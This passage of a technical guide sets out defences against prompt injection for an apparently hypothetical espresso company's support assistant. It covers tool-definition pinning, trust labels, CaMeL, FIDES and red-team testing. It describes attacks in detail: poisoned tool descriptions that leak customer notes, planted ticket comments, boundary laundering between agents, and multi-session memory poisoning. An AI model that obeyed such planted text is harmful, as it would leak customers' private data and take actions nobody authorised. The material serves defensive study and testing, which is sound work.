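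Automatic scanning catches only some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from public servers. Six of those false alarms were legitimate references to another tool on the same server, such as advice to use it instead. The scanner missed attacks in which the instruction was presented as a policy or written in another language. Scenarios that combined an instruction in Chinese or German with a claim about compliance succeeded 66.0% of the time, so reviewers need a translation before they approve a description they can't read.

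Another approach is to discard the supplier's description. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions TRUSTDESC, which generates a description from the tool's code. The espresso company could more simply write its own descriptions of the four or five ticketing functions it uses. None of the supplier's metadata would then reach the model, but the company would have to keep its descriptions accurate, and the supplier could still send harmful text in a tool result.

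Showing the full description to users makes sense when a programmer installs tools on her own computer. But a customer with a broken espresso machine can't judge whether a ticketing schema is reasonable, so the company's lead developer has to review it for her.

### Pinning an approved definition

Once the developer has approved a definition, software can check that it stays the same. As with the packages in ordinary software, the check relies on a hash. The complication is that the server can write the same definition in several ways. JSON, the format MCP uses, allows the fields of an object in any order and with any spacing between them, and each variation would produce a different hash. The client therefore first rewrites the definition in a single fixed form, with the field names sorted and optional spacing removed, which is called *canonical serialisation*. For a tool with definition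 $d_i$, it stores

$$h_i = H(\mathrm{canon}(d_i))$$

where $\mathrm{canon}$ produces the fixed form and $H$ is the hash function. Whenever it fetches the list again, it computes $h_i'$ from the new definition and offers the tool to the model only if $h_i' = h_i$.

The hashed definition has to include everything that might reach the model, such as the descriptions inside the schema, the permitted and default values, and the annotations. Any rewriting before hashing must leave the text of these fields unchanged. If it removed invisible characters, an attacker could add them later without changing the hash. It is safest to give the model exactly the text that the software hashed.

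The client should also block any tool that has no stored hash. Otherwise, a server could add a new tool without changing the approved ones. The client should compare the complete list, which may arrive in several pages if it is long. MCP allows those pages to reflect the list at different times.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a wrapper that sits between the application and the server and pins both the tool descriptions and the general instructions that a server can send. It uses *trust on first use*, recording the first version it receives and reporting later changes. If that first version is malicious, the wrapper will pin it anyway, so someone still has to review it.

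A *signed manifest* adds information about who published the list. The supplier hashes all its tool definitions and signs the hashes with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. This guards against someone altering the list on its way to the client. That could happen because MCP lets a server mark its list as public, and any shared gateway may then store it and pass it on to other users. But a supplier, or an intruder who steals its key, can also sign a harmful description, so the company still needs its own stored hashes.

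### A changed description in the ticketing tool

Suppose the ticketing supplier adds an optional parameter called `background` to `create_repair`. In the parameter's description, the supplier asks for everything known about the customer, including notes from earlier conversations. The tool's name and main description stay the same.

Without pinning, the assistant starts filling in the new field at its next session. It copies a customer's saved notes, including her home address and a remark about her health, into the repair request sent to the supplier. The repair goes ahead normally, and the list of calls shows `create_repair`, which is what the customer asked for.

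With pinning, the hash no longer matches, so the application withholds the new definition from the model. It sends the lead developer a comparison of the two versions with the new parameter highlighted. Meanwhile, it can keep giving the model the approved definition from the catalogue. Calls in the old form should still work because the new parameter is optional. If the supplier had made it required, those calls would fail, and the assistant would have to pass repairs to staff.

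The developer then has to decide whether a repair supplier needs the notes. The change might be an attack, or a product manager at the supplier may believe that more background helps the technicians. The developer can refuse the change without knowing which. If she accepts it, perhaps with a narrower field for the fault's history, she should test the new definition with the assistant's current model before storing its hash.

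The same block would have occurred if the supplier had only corrected a spelling mistake. Such false alarms are the main drawback of pinning, and a supplier that rewords its descriptions every week will cause many of them. A clear comparison of the pinned and new versions makes each one quick to resolve.

As with pinned packages, a matching hash proves only that the definition hasn't changed since approval, not that the tool is safe. If the developer had approved the definition without noticing the `background` parameter, the hash would match every day while the notes went out. It would also match if the supplier changed only its server, to copy every ticket to another company. To limit those losses, the company has to restrict what the assistant can send, whichever tool it uses.

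### Separate names and fewer tools

If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the model or the client might use the wrong one. An attacker can arrange this. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. The framework Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names when it registers tools, which is largely why only 16.6% of attacks on it succeeded.

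The usual solution is to give each server its own *namespace*, a prefix on its tool names, as in `tickets.search` and `courier.search`. The company should choose the prefix, since MCP doesn't guarantee that servers' self-reported names are unique. A prefix prevents one tool from replacing another, but the courier's description can still include a rule about the ticketing tool. To keep such a rule from affecting how the model uses the ticketing tool, the company must keep the two descriptions in separate context windows.

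The simplest way to keep them apart is to load only the tools that a task needs. A customer who asks how to descale her machine needs no ticketing or courier tools, and a description that isn't in the context window can't influence the answer. If she later asks for a repair, the application can load the ticketing tools. Ordinary software should choose the tools based on the type of request. If the system instead searched all available descriptions for the best match, the suppliers' wording would determine which tools it loaded, and a poisoned or merely exaggerated description could get its tool selected.

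### What MCP requires

MCP's page on tools distinguishes what clients and servers must do from what they should do.

| Subject | Provision in the July 2026 revision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Required |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Servers validate inputs and sanitise outputs | Required |
| Sensitive operations | Clients ask the user to confirm and show the inputs | Recommended |
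| Tool results | Clients validate them before they reach the model | Recommended |
| Changes to the tool list | Servers that support notifications send one to clients that subscribed | Recommended |
| Duplicate names | Clients that combine servers use a prefix or a similar method | Recommended |
| Pinning, hashing, signing or renewed approval | No provision on the page | Left to developers |

The duties on servers protect users from careless suppliers but not from malicious ones, who will ignore them. Notifications have the same limitation, because a malicious server can change a description without sending one. Rashidi also points out that notifications are meant to refresh a stored list, not to obtain the user's consent again.

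The requirement on annotations doesn't mention a tool's main description, where most of the published attacks put their instructions. Annotations have a different weakness, because an application may skip its confirmation step for a tool marked as read-only. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that an untrusted server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. It recommends network controls or isolation wherever a company needs a guarantee. The post also reports that most clients treat every installed server as trusted.

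The July revision did close one gap by barring a server's tool list from differing between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Under the earlier rules, a server could have shown a reviewer one list and the live assistant another. The list may still depend on the client's credentials, so the espresso company should review the tools with the same credentials as its assistant. A dishonest server can also break the rule about connections, which is a reason to run the hash check in the live application as well as during the review.

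The company will probably have to run that check itself. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these problems to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their software. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the framework Haystack, took a similar view but promised to explain the risk better in its documentation. The libraries could include a hash comparison with very little effort. Their developers can reasonably say that they can't know which suppliers a company trusts, but the comparison doesn't depend on knowing that.

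## Limiting what untrusted content can cause

A ticketing supplier can pass every review and keep its tool descriptions unchanged, but still return a comment that an attacker wrote. Some hostile text will reach the support assistant whatever the company does, so the company also has to limit what that text can cause.

### Privileges that drop with what the model reads

The simplest way to do this is to drop a model's privileges to those of anyone whose text it processes, which is the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange mentioned earlier. In David C's example, a model reading a random outsider's email shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

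When a context window holds text from several people, as it usually does, the model should keep only the privileges they all share. Ordinary access control can't determine which privileges those are, because it checks only whether a credential permits a request. In Microsoft's example, a Slack credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The software therefore has to track what the agent has read.

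### Trust labels

A *trust label* is a mark that ordinary software attaches to a piece of content. It states how far the company trusts the source and limits what the content may influence. The espresso company could take its labels from the "possible writers" column of its register, with 2 for text that its staff wrote or approved, 1 for text from the logged-in customer, and 0 for text that anyone could have written. The label of a context window $C$ is the lowest label among its parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

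$$\ell(C) = \min\big(\ell(c_1), \dots, \ell(c_n)\big)$$

Each action $a$ has a requirement $r(a)$, and the software carries out the action only if

$$\ell(C) \ge r(a)$$

Suppose drafting a reply for staff to check requires 0, opening a repair for the customer's own machine requires 1, and paying a refund requires 2.

| What the window contains | Label | Draft a reply | Open a repair | Pay a refund |
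|---|---|---|---|---|
| A support manager's request and a help article | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus a ticket the customer wrote while logged in | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, plus a forum post | 0 | Yes | No | No |

Once the assistant has read the customer's ticket, the software lets it draft a reply but not issue a refund. The block doesn't depend on the ticket's wording, so an attacker can't get around it by rephrasing the ticket. It also stops legitimate refund requests, which a member of staff then has to handle.

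This method is called *information-flow control*, and it is much older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced Microsoft's FIDES and added a second label for who may read each piece of content. If $R(c_i)$ is the set of people allowed to read piece $c_i$, then text derived from the whole window may go only to

$$R(C) = R(c_1) \cap \dots \cap R(c_n)$$

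A customer and support staff might both be able to read her saved notes, while only staff can read an internal price list. The software would then allow a message that draws on both to go only to staff. This check would have blocked the last step of EchoLeak if the software had counted loading an image as sending data.

The reader label limits leaks, but it wouldn't stop instructions in a forum post from making the assistant cancel someone's repair. The trust label would stop that, but it would let the assistant send private data to any destination named in a trusted request.

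### When everything carries the lowest label

In the last row of the table, one forum post is enough to block the customer's repair. A label never rises on its own, so if an agent works for hours or rereads its own notes, everything it handles will soon have the lowest label. Researchers call this *label creep*.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect using AgentDojo, whose tasks take place in four simulated settings. They added label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and tested it without any attacks. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. The rate didn't fall on travel tasks, because the agent could still use most of the tools it needed after reading untrusted text.

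In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to vary the number of agents, their types and the connections between them. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but none fully prevented the loss. They concluded that systems also need safe ways to relax a label.

An *isolated reader* can slow label creep. A second model with no tools reads the forum post in its own context window. The main model receives only the name of a variable that stands for the result. It can pass that name to a tool, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the *dual LLM pattern*. Because the forum post never enters the main model's window, that window keeps its label.

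Sometimes the main model has to know something about the text before it can choose what to do. The software can then restrict the reader to a *structured output*, such as yes or no, or one entry from a list. A choice among $k$ options conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit and a choice among four types of fault at most two. That is too little to carry an instruction, but the attacker may still control which option the reader picks. If "yes" means that the customer qualifies for a refund, an attacker who controls the answer can get a refund he isn't owed. Structured outputs are therefore safe only when the company could accept the consequences of every possible answer.

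Software can also raise a label after a check that justifies it. This is called *controlled relabelling*. If an emailed ticket contains a serial number, the application can look it up in the sales records and use the copy stored there. Costa and colleagues mention relabelling a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors weakens the guarantee, and the classifiers' record so far supports that warning.

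Other researchers would make the labels less strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using labels to estimate how much information an output carries from each source. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label and passes the label on only where the content causally contributed to the new text. That should slow label creep a lot. But the software has to estimate what influenced a model, and an attacker can try to make that estimate wrong, so the company again relies on a probability.

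A more cautious method, which Costa and colleagues attribute to Siddiqui and others, finds the messages that shaped a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. Running the model repeatedly takes time, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists delay and label creep among the main drawbacks of information-flow control.

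### CaMeL

CaMeL is an agent design built around an isolated reader. It has a planning model, a reading model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan.

The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the customer whose machine shows error E4, a simplified version might be:

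```python
tickets = get_tickets(customer)
fault = ask_reader("Which error code is reported?", tickets, ErrorCode)
machine = get_registered_machine(customer)
create_repair(serial=machine.serial, fault=fault)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When a line requires understanding free text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which has no tools and returns a value of the requested type. The planning model never receives the tickets or the value.

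Suppose a comment on an old ticket contains an instruction to send out a free replacement machine. The planning model finished the program before the system fetched the comment, and no line in the program orders a machine. The comment may well mislead the reading model, but that model can only return an error code. At worst, the comment changes the code from E4 to another one, and the technician brings the wrong part.

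To limit this remaining influence, the interpreter attaches *capabilities* to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a record of the value's sources and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that takes the call, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns allow or deny with a reason. The espresso company could write a policy that denies a repair if the serial number came from a ticket comment.

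The guarantee is called *control-flow integrity*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that the agent keeps to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if an attacker completely controls what the reading model returns.

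The guarantee depends on CaMeL's assumptions. A program that pays a refund if a ticket reports a broken machine will also pay one if the report is false. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions and any text the customer pastes into her request, so malicious instructions in either go straight to the planning model. The company therefore still needs to review and pin tool descriptions, as described in the last section. Because the customer is the user here, CaMeL would also let her ask for a refund directly, so the company has to leave refunds out of the tools it gives to customers' sessions.

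Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's task after that text, or removing unneeded tools at the start. They describe the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), a rival defence, CaMeL was significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, because it has to write a program, often rewrite it after an error, and call the reading model for each piece of free text.

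### Several agents, and rules about order

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2, and asked them to summarise information about job applicants and send it to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both correctly treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and added a line that emailed the data out.

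The researchers call this *boundary laundering* and show that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for trusted instructions and data, and only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The weakness is real, but the attacks in this benchmark rarely exploited it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

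CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. It may also detect a forbidden step only after an hour of permitted work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the map against rules about the order of steps before anything runs. For the espresso company, a rule might be that the program can't issue a refund before confirming that the machine has come back. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

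The check can reject some safe programs because it assumes that loops may run any number of times. Conditions that depend on actual values, such as who may read a document, still can't be checked until the program runs.

### What FIDES blocks and what it costs

The planning model in FIDES works step by step, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program in advance. It receives any tool result that wouldn't lower the label of its context window, and the software replaces the rest with variables. For example, the model might receive the dates from a list of emails but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

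Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and create the event if there is one. An isolated reader first answers yes or no, which the planning model sees. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar without seeing its contents. The yes or no came from an untrusted source, so the policy has to make an exception for that single bit.

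Their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o put a price on the protection. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
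| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, meaning the agent in the second row. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. The paper also reports a 6.3% loss, but that is for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, with the label checks switched off. Switching them off isn't a realistic option, because FIDES then let 21 injections through. Without the checks, nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

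A stronger model recovers much of the loss. With the checks on, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks using o1, compared with 41% using a weaker model, mostly because o1 was better at using the variables. Since o1 is now an old model, current ones probably do better.

The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has no such list of where attacks will come from. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw the amounts, which counted as trusted, and changed the password because one was large. Outside the benchmark, anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker could trigger the same change by sending a large one.

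Costa and colleagues also state that their guarantee covers only data an agent sends directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the data it uses. If the assistant requested urgent repairs only for customers with a medical condition, the supplier could work out which customers had one.

### Six design patterns

A company doesn't need a full label system if its assistant has a narrow job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, and describe six restricted designs that come closer.

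| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Through the user's message, get the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the software combines the answers | Get his own document misjudged |
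| Dual LLM | A planning model with tools handles variables whose contents only an isolated reader sees | Put false values into the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and the software runs it on the untrusted data | Put false values into the program's data |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

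CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation. In their example of context minimisation, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to obtain a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote using the price from the database, without the text meant to lower it.

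The espresso company could handle much of its traffic with an action selector. A customer who asks about her order or password needs a link to the right page, and no outside text has to enter the context window. But an action selector can't answer a question about error E4 if the answer is only on the forum. So the company might run two assistants, one that reads the forum and has no tools, and one that opens repairs and never reads the forum.

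### Meta's Rule of Two

Designers can check a system against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) in a few minutes. The rule lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs (A), has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and can change things or communicate externally (C). An agent should have no more than two of these within one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable way to check them.

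The support assistant has all three, since it reads the forum, has the customer's notes, and opens repairs. To comply, the company could exclude text from strangers, take away the notes and the ticketing system, or have staff approve each change. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For example, an agent might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

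The rule is a coarse form of trust labels, with only two levels and one verdict for the whole session. This makes it easy to apply, but also makes it easy to misjudge an agent's risk. For example, an agent with properties A and C looks acceptable, but if it can order espresso machines, a forum post might make it order some. The rule catches this only if the company counts the ordering system as sensitive. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement.

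### Products and the Agent Control Standard

Developers can now get some of this ready-made. Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software library for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, May 2026). Each piece of content carries a trust label and a confidentiality label. The labels follow the content through tool calls, and the software checks them before a sensitive tool runs.

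The Agent Control Standard is meant to spare companies with agents on several platforms from rewriting their rules for each one. Its founders published version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that they had donated the standard to its generative AI project. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, the standard defines how agent platforms expose *hooks* and how safety policies act through them. A hook is a point where the platform pauses and consults a separate policy before the agent continues.

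According to the Agent Control Standard's launch announcement, the policy can allow a step, deny it or modify it. Fogel (2026), whose employer Pillar Security helped to found the standard and sells products based on it, adds that a policy can ask a person or defer the decision. He also mentions hooks on retrieval and on memory reads and writes, so one policy could cover most of the surfaces in the espresso company's register. The standard also has a layer for tracing what an agent did and another for inspecting the agent's components.

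Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials. It defines eight checkpoints, including before and after every model and tool call, and its policies can allow, warn, deny or escalate. It compares the labels on data with a tool's clearance, and it blocks the action if the check itself breaks down.

Both projects define where a check happens and how the platform enforces the result, but the company has to write the rules itself, such as one requiring staff approval for refunds. The policy can also use only the information that the application reports. In Microsoft's design, each check is independent, so the application has to include anything the policy needs from the earlier conversation in the *snapshot* it supplies. If the application doesn't record that the assistant has read a forum post, the policy will approve the repair as though the assistant had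 never read it.

### Human approval

All of these designs eventually send some actions to a person for approval. If there are too many requests, that person may start approving them without reading them, as can happen with requests to confirm saved notes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Costa and colleagues, and Meta all warn of this without measuring it.

Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose the support assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, with three tool calls in each. If staff had to approve every call, they would see 3,000 requests a day and would soon stop reading them. If they have to approve only actions whose requirement exceeds the label of the context window, and 2% of conversations involve a refund, they will see about 20.

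The request should also give the reviewer facts she can check. For a €400 refund, it should show the amount, the account, the order from the sales records, and the fact that the reason for the refund comes from an emailed comment from an unverified sender. Asking only "Approve refund of €400?" encourages her to approve it without checking. A system that tracks sources, as CaMeL does, already has this information, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such tracking to make human checks more effective.

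Who approves an action also matters. The customer can confirm that she wants a repair, since the machine is hers, but she has an obvious interest in approving her own refund. For some tasks, nobody is available to approve anything. Meta concedes that its rule suits background tasks poorly, because stopping for a person disrupts them or achieves little.

### Lost tasks and the work of writing policies

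An agent that completes half its tasks is arguably of little use, however secure it is. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that most of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a user might reasonably want but which looks exactly like an injection.

The loss should be smaller for an assistant with a narrow job. Most customers of the espresso company want information, and drafting an answer requires no trust. If a refund is blocked, the assistant can still prepare it for staff to approve. The company can also match the protection to the stakes. Even the best model in Anthropic's July comparison occasionally followed an injection, which the company might accept for a repair that staff can cancel, but not when money is involved.

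Writing the policies is also a burden, because somebody has to label every source, set a requirement for every action and revise both whenever a supplier adds a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies at all, partly because any set they picked would have been arbitrary. Their 0.0% result therefore shows that attackers couldn't change the agents' plans, but not what false data could do within those plans.

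The effort of writing a policy depends mostly on the number of tools. FIDES needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo. The support assistant uses four or five ticketing functions, and its register already lists who can write to each source, so its policy would fit on a page. A policy for a personal assistant with access to someone's whole digital life is much harder to write, because the same action can be welcome one day and harmful the next. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, and for a general assistant, deciding on those bounds takes most of the effort.

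Whatever the policy leaves out should be forbidden by default. Otherwise a newly added tool has no limits until someone remembers to write them.

### Permitted answers that are false

An assistant whose actions are limited can still give false answers, such as a fraudster's phone number from a planted forum post. An isolated reader still has to write text based on what it reads, and Costa and colleagues point out that one hostile email among three can make it return an empty summary. They didn't count attacks that only altered text as successful. Meta likewise says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response.

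That is a good reason to keep the controls on the index and on memory, but labels can also help here. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, and note that the software can check them against a policy where they aren't. The espresso company could treat a few types of statement as actions with their own requirements. Phone numbers, web addresses and bank details have a recognisable form, so ordinary software can find them in a reply and remove any that don't appear in the company's records. For warranty terms, the model could choose the relevant clause and the application could then insert it word for word from the official document.

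Free-text advice has no such form. If a forum post recommends a descaling fluid that damages the pump, a label won't show that the advice is bad.

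## Testing, monitoring and recovery

Bad advice about descaling fluid could pass every control described so far, and the espresso company might learn of it only when customers' pumps began to fail. Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing, such as when a developer replaces the search software and forgets to carry over the limit on forum passages. The company can find some of these failures by attacking its own assistant, but it has to spot the rest in live use and repair the damage.

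### Tests in each ingestion surface

The team in Bahmad's example attacked the chat box thoroughly but never planted anything in the knowledge base. A tester can avoid that mistake by going through the register and planting hostile text in each source the way an outsider would. For the forum, that means posting from a new account. The tests should run on a copy of the system with invented customers, because a planted falsehood could otherwise reach a real one. The copy's tools should record an order without shipping a machine.

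| Where the tester plants text | What to check on the way | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Whether the index picked it up and the search returned it | The assistant promises a replacement that the terms don't allow |
| Translated help article | Whether a reviewer stopped it | The assistant gives out a false phone number |
| Comment emailed to the ticket address | Whether the tool result contained it | The assistant changes a delivery address |
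| Tool description on a test server | Whether the hash check blocked it | The assistant sends saved notes to the supplier |
| Text that the assistant may save as a note | Whether it saved the note, and whether a later session loaded it | A later session acts on the note |
| Attachment | Whether text extraction kept any hidden words | The assistant opens a repair that nobody requested |

The middle column shows why an attack failed. If the search never returned the planted post, the test didn't measure whether the post would have misled the model, and the search could return it after a small change. The tester should therefore also put the post directly into the context window and test the model's response separately.

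Software can run some of these checks on every live request. Bahmad suggests checking that passages come only from the right customer's index, and that the arguments of a tool call come from the current session, not injected text. The second check works only if software tracks the origin of each value, as CaMeL does. Rejecting passages with instruction-like wording, as he also suggests, would block much of the espresso company's own manuals.

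Each test attack needs a harmless counterpart, such as a customer who really has moved house, because Gao and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering can also block unusual but benign memories.

### AgentDojo and the limits of a fixed test set

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) scores an agent on both resistance to attacks and success at ordinary tasks. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace, each with its own data and tools to read and change it. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The test software inserts the attacker's text into data that a tool will return. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

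Because code scores the tests, laboratories that run the same ones can compare their results, including those for CaMeL and its rivals. The method's weakness is that comparison requires a shared set of tasks and attacks, and developers can tune a defence to a published set, deliberately or not. Attackers who rewrite their text after each failure aren't limited to that set, and they did better against the Waterloo group's models.

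The standard tests also leave out much of the register. They put hostile text in tool results, so they don't cover poisoned tool descriptions. Each task ends within one session, so they can't show whether a planted memory affects a later one. AgentDojo is useful for choosing between models or defences, but the company has to write its own tests to find out whether a ticket comment can redirect an espresso machine.

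### Tests that span several sessions

An assistant with memory can pass a test and still act on planted text days later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, as the colleague explains in an article in Stuff. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks on individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

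Some attacks also made an agent's behaviour look worse, then better, before they succeeded. A tester who stopped when the agent seemed to have recovered would have wrongly concluded that the attack had failed. This supports running longer tests, but the article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many more attacks they would catch.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem. They joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions that shared a memory but each started with a fresh context window. In one session, they added hostile text to a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They recorded whether the text entered memory, whether later sessions retrieved it, and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

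The test used five memory systems and GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model also rewrote the hostile text repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs, to make it more effective in later sessions. The table shows how often the agent followed the hostile text.

| Memory system | Original text: same session | Original text: later tasks | Rewritten text: same session | Rewritten text: later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
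| A-MEM | 25.27% | 21.02% | 19.35% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 23.12% | 7.76% | 4.30% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 24.19% | 15.30% | 25.81% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 20.97% | 7.90% | 9.68% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 23.12% | 20.38% | 24.73% | 29.76% |

In all five systems, the original text was more likely to make the agent misbehave immediately than in any given later task, while the rewritten text was more likely to cause misbehavior in a later task. Someone testing only the first session would have concluded that rewriting weakened the attack on A-MEM, although it more than doubled the attack's effect on later tasks.

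The contents of memory before an attack also affect whether it succeeds. Sunil and colleagues found that a few genuine entries sharply reduced one attack's success. Yang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, loading about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. Letta had been among the most vulnerable systems, but the attack then had no later effect in any of 124 runs. With Memora, the agent still followed the hostile text at least once in 45.16% of runs. Existing entries are therefore not a dependable defence, and testing products with empty memories can rank them in the wrong order.

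These experiments included no defences, and Luna both acted as the agent and judged the results. The espresso company could run its own version by creating a test customer with realistic notes, planting a ticket comment, and following her through ten ordinary conversations. The test system needs a clock that the tester can move forward, so that notes expire and month-end requests arrive within an afternoon.

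### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts through the forum and all of them fail. An attack that works once in 200 attempts would still have a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so the true success rate could be well above zero. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the rate $p$ at which a clean run of $n$ attempts would have only a 5% chance of happening:

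$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. For 300 clean attempts, it is 1%. If the rate really were 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but attempts on an assistant aren't, because they share a model, a set of controls and often much of their wording. Some attacks work repeatedly while others never do. In Anthropic's July comparison, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of at least one success in 15, but Anthropic estimated the chance at 20.0%.

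Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. As David C notes, an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so his hundredth attempt benefits from what he learned in the previous 99. But a moderator may ban his account after the fifth. The 63% therefore illustrates how small rates add up, and it could be too high or too low for a particular attacker.

Repeated tests cause the same problem for the upper bound. The outside firm that tested Claude Code's auto mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Treating the 720 clean attempts as independent gives a bound of about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario may tend to succeed or fail together, so a more cautious calculation counts only the 72 scenarios and gives about 4%. Neither bound covers attacks unlike the scenarios tested, such as Rehberger's.

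### Testing again after a change

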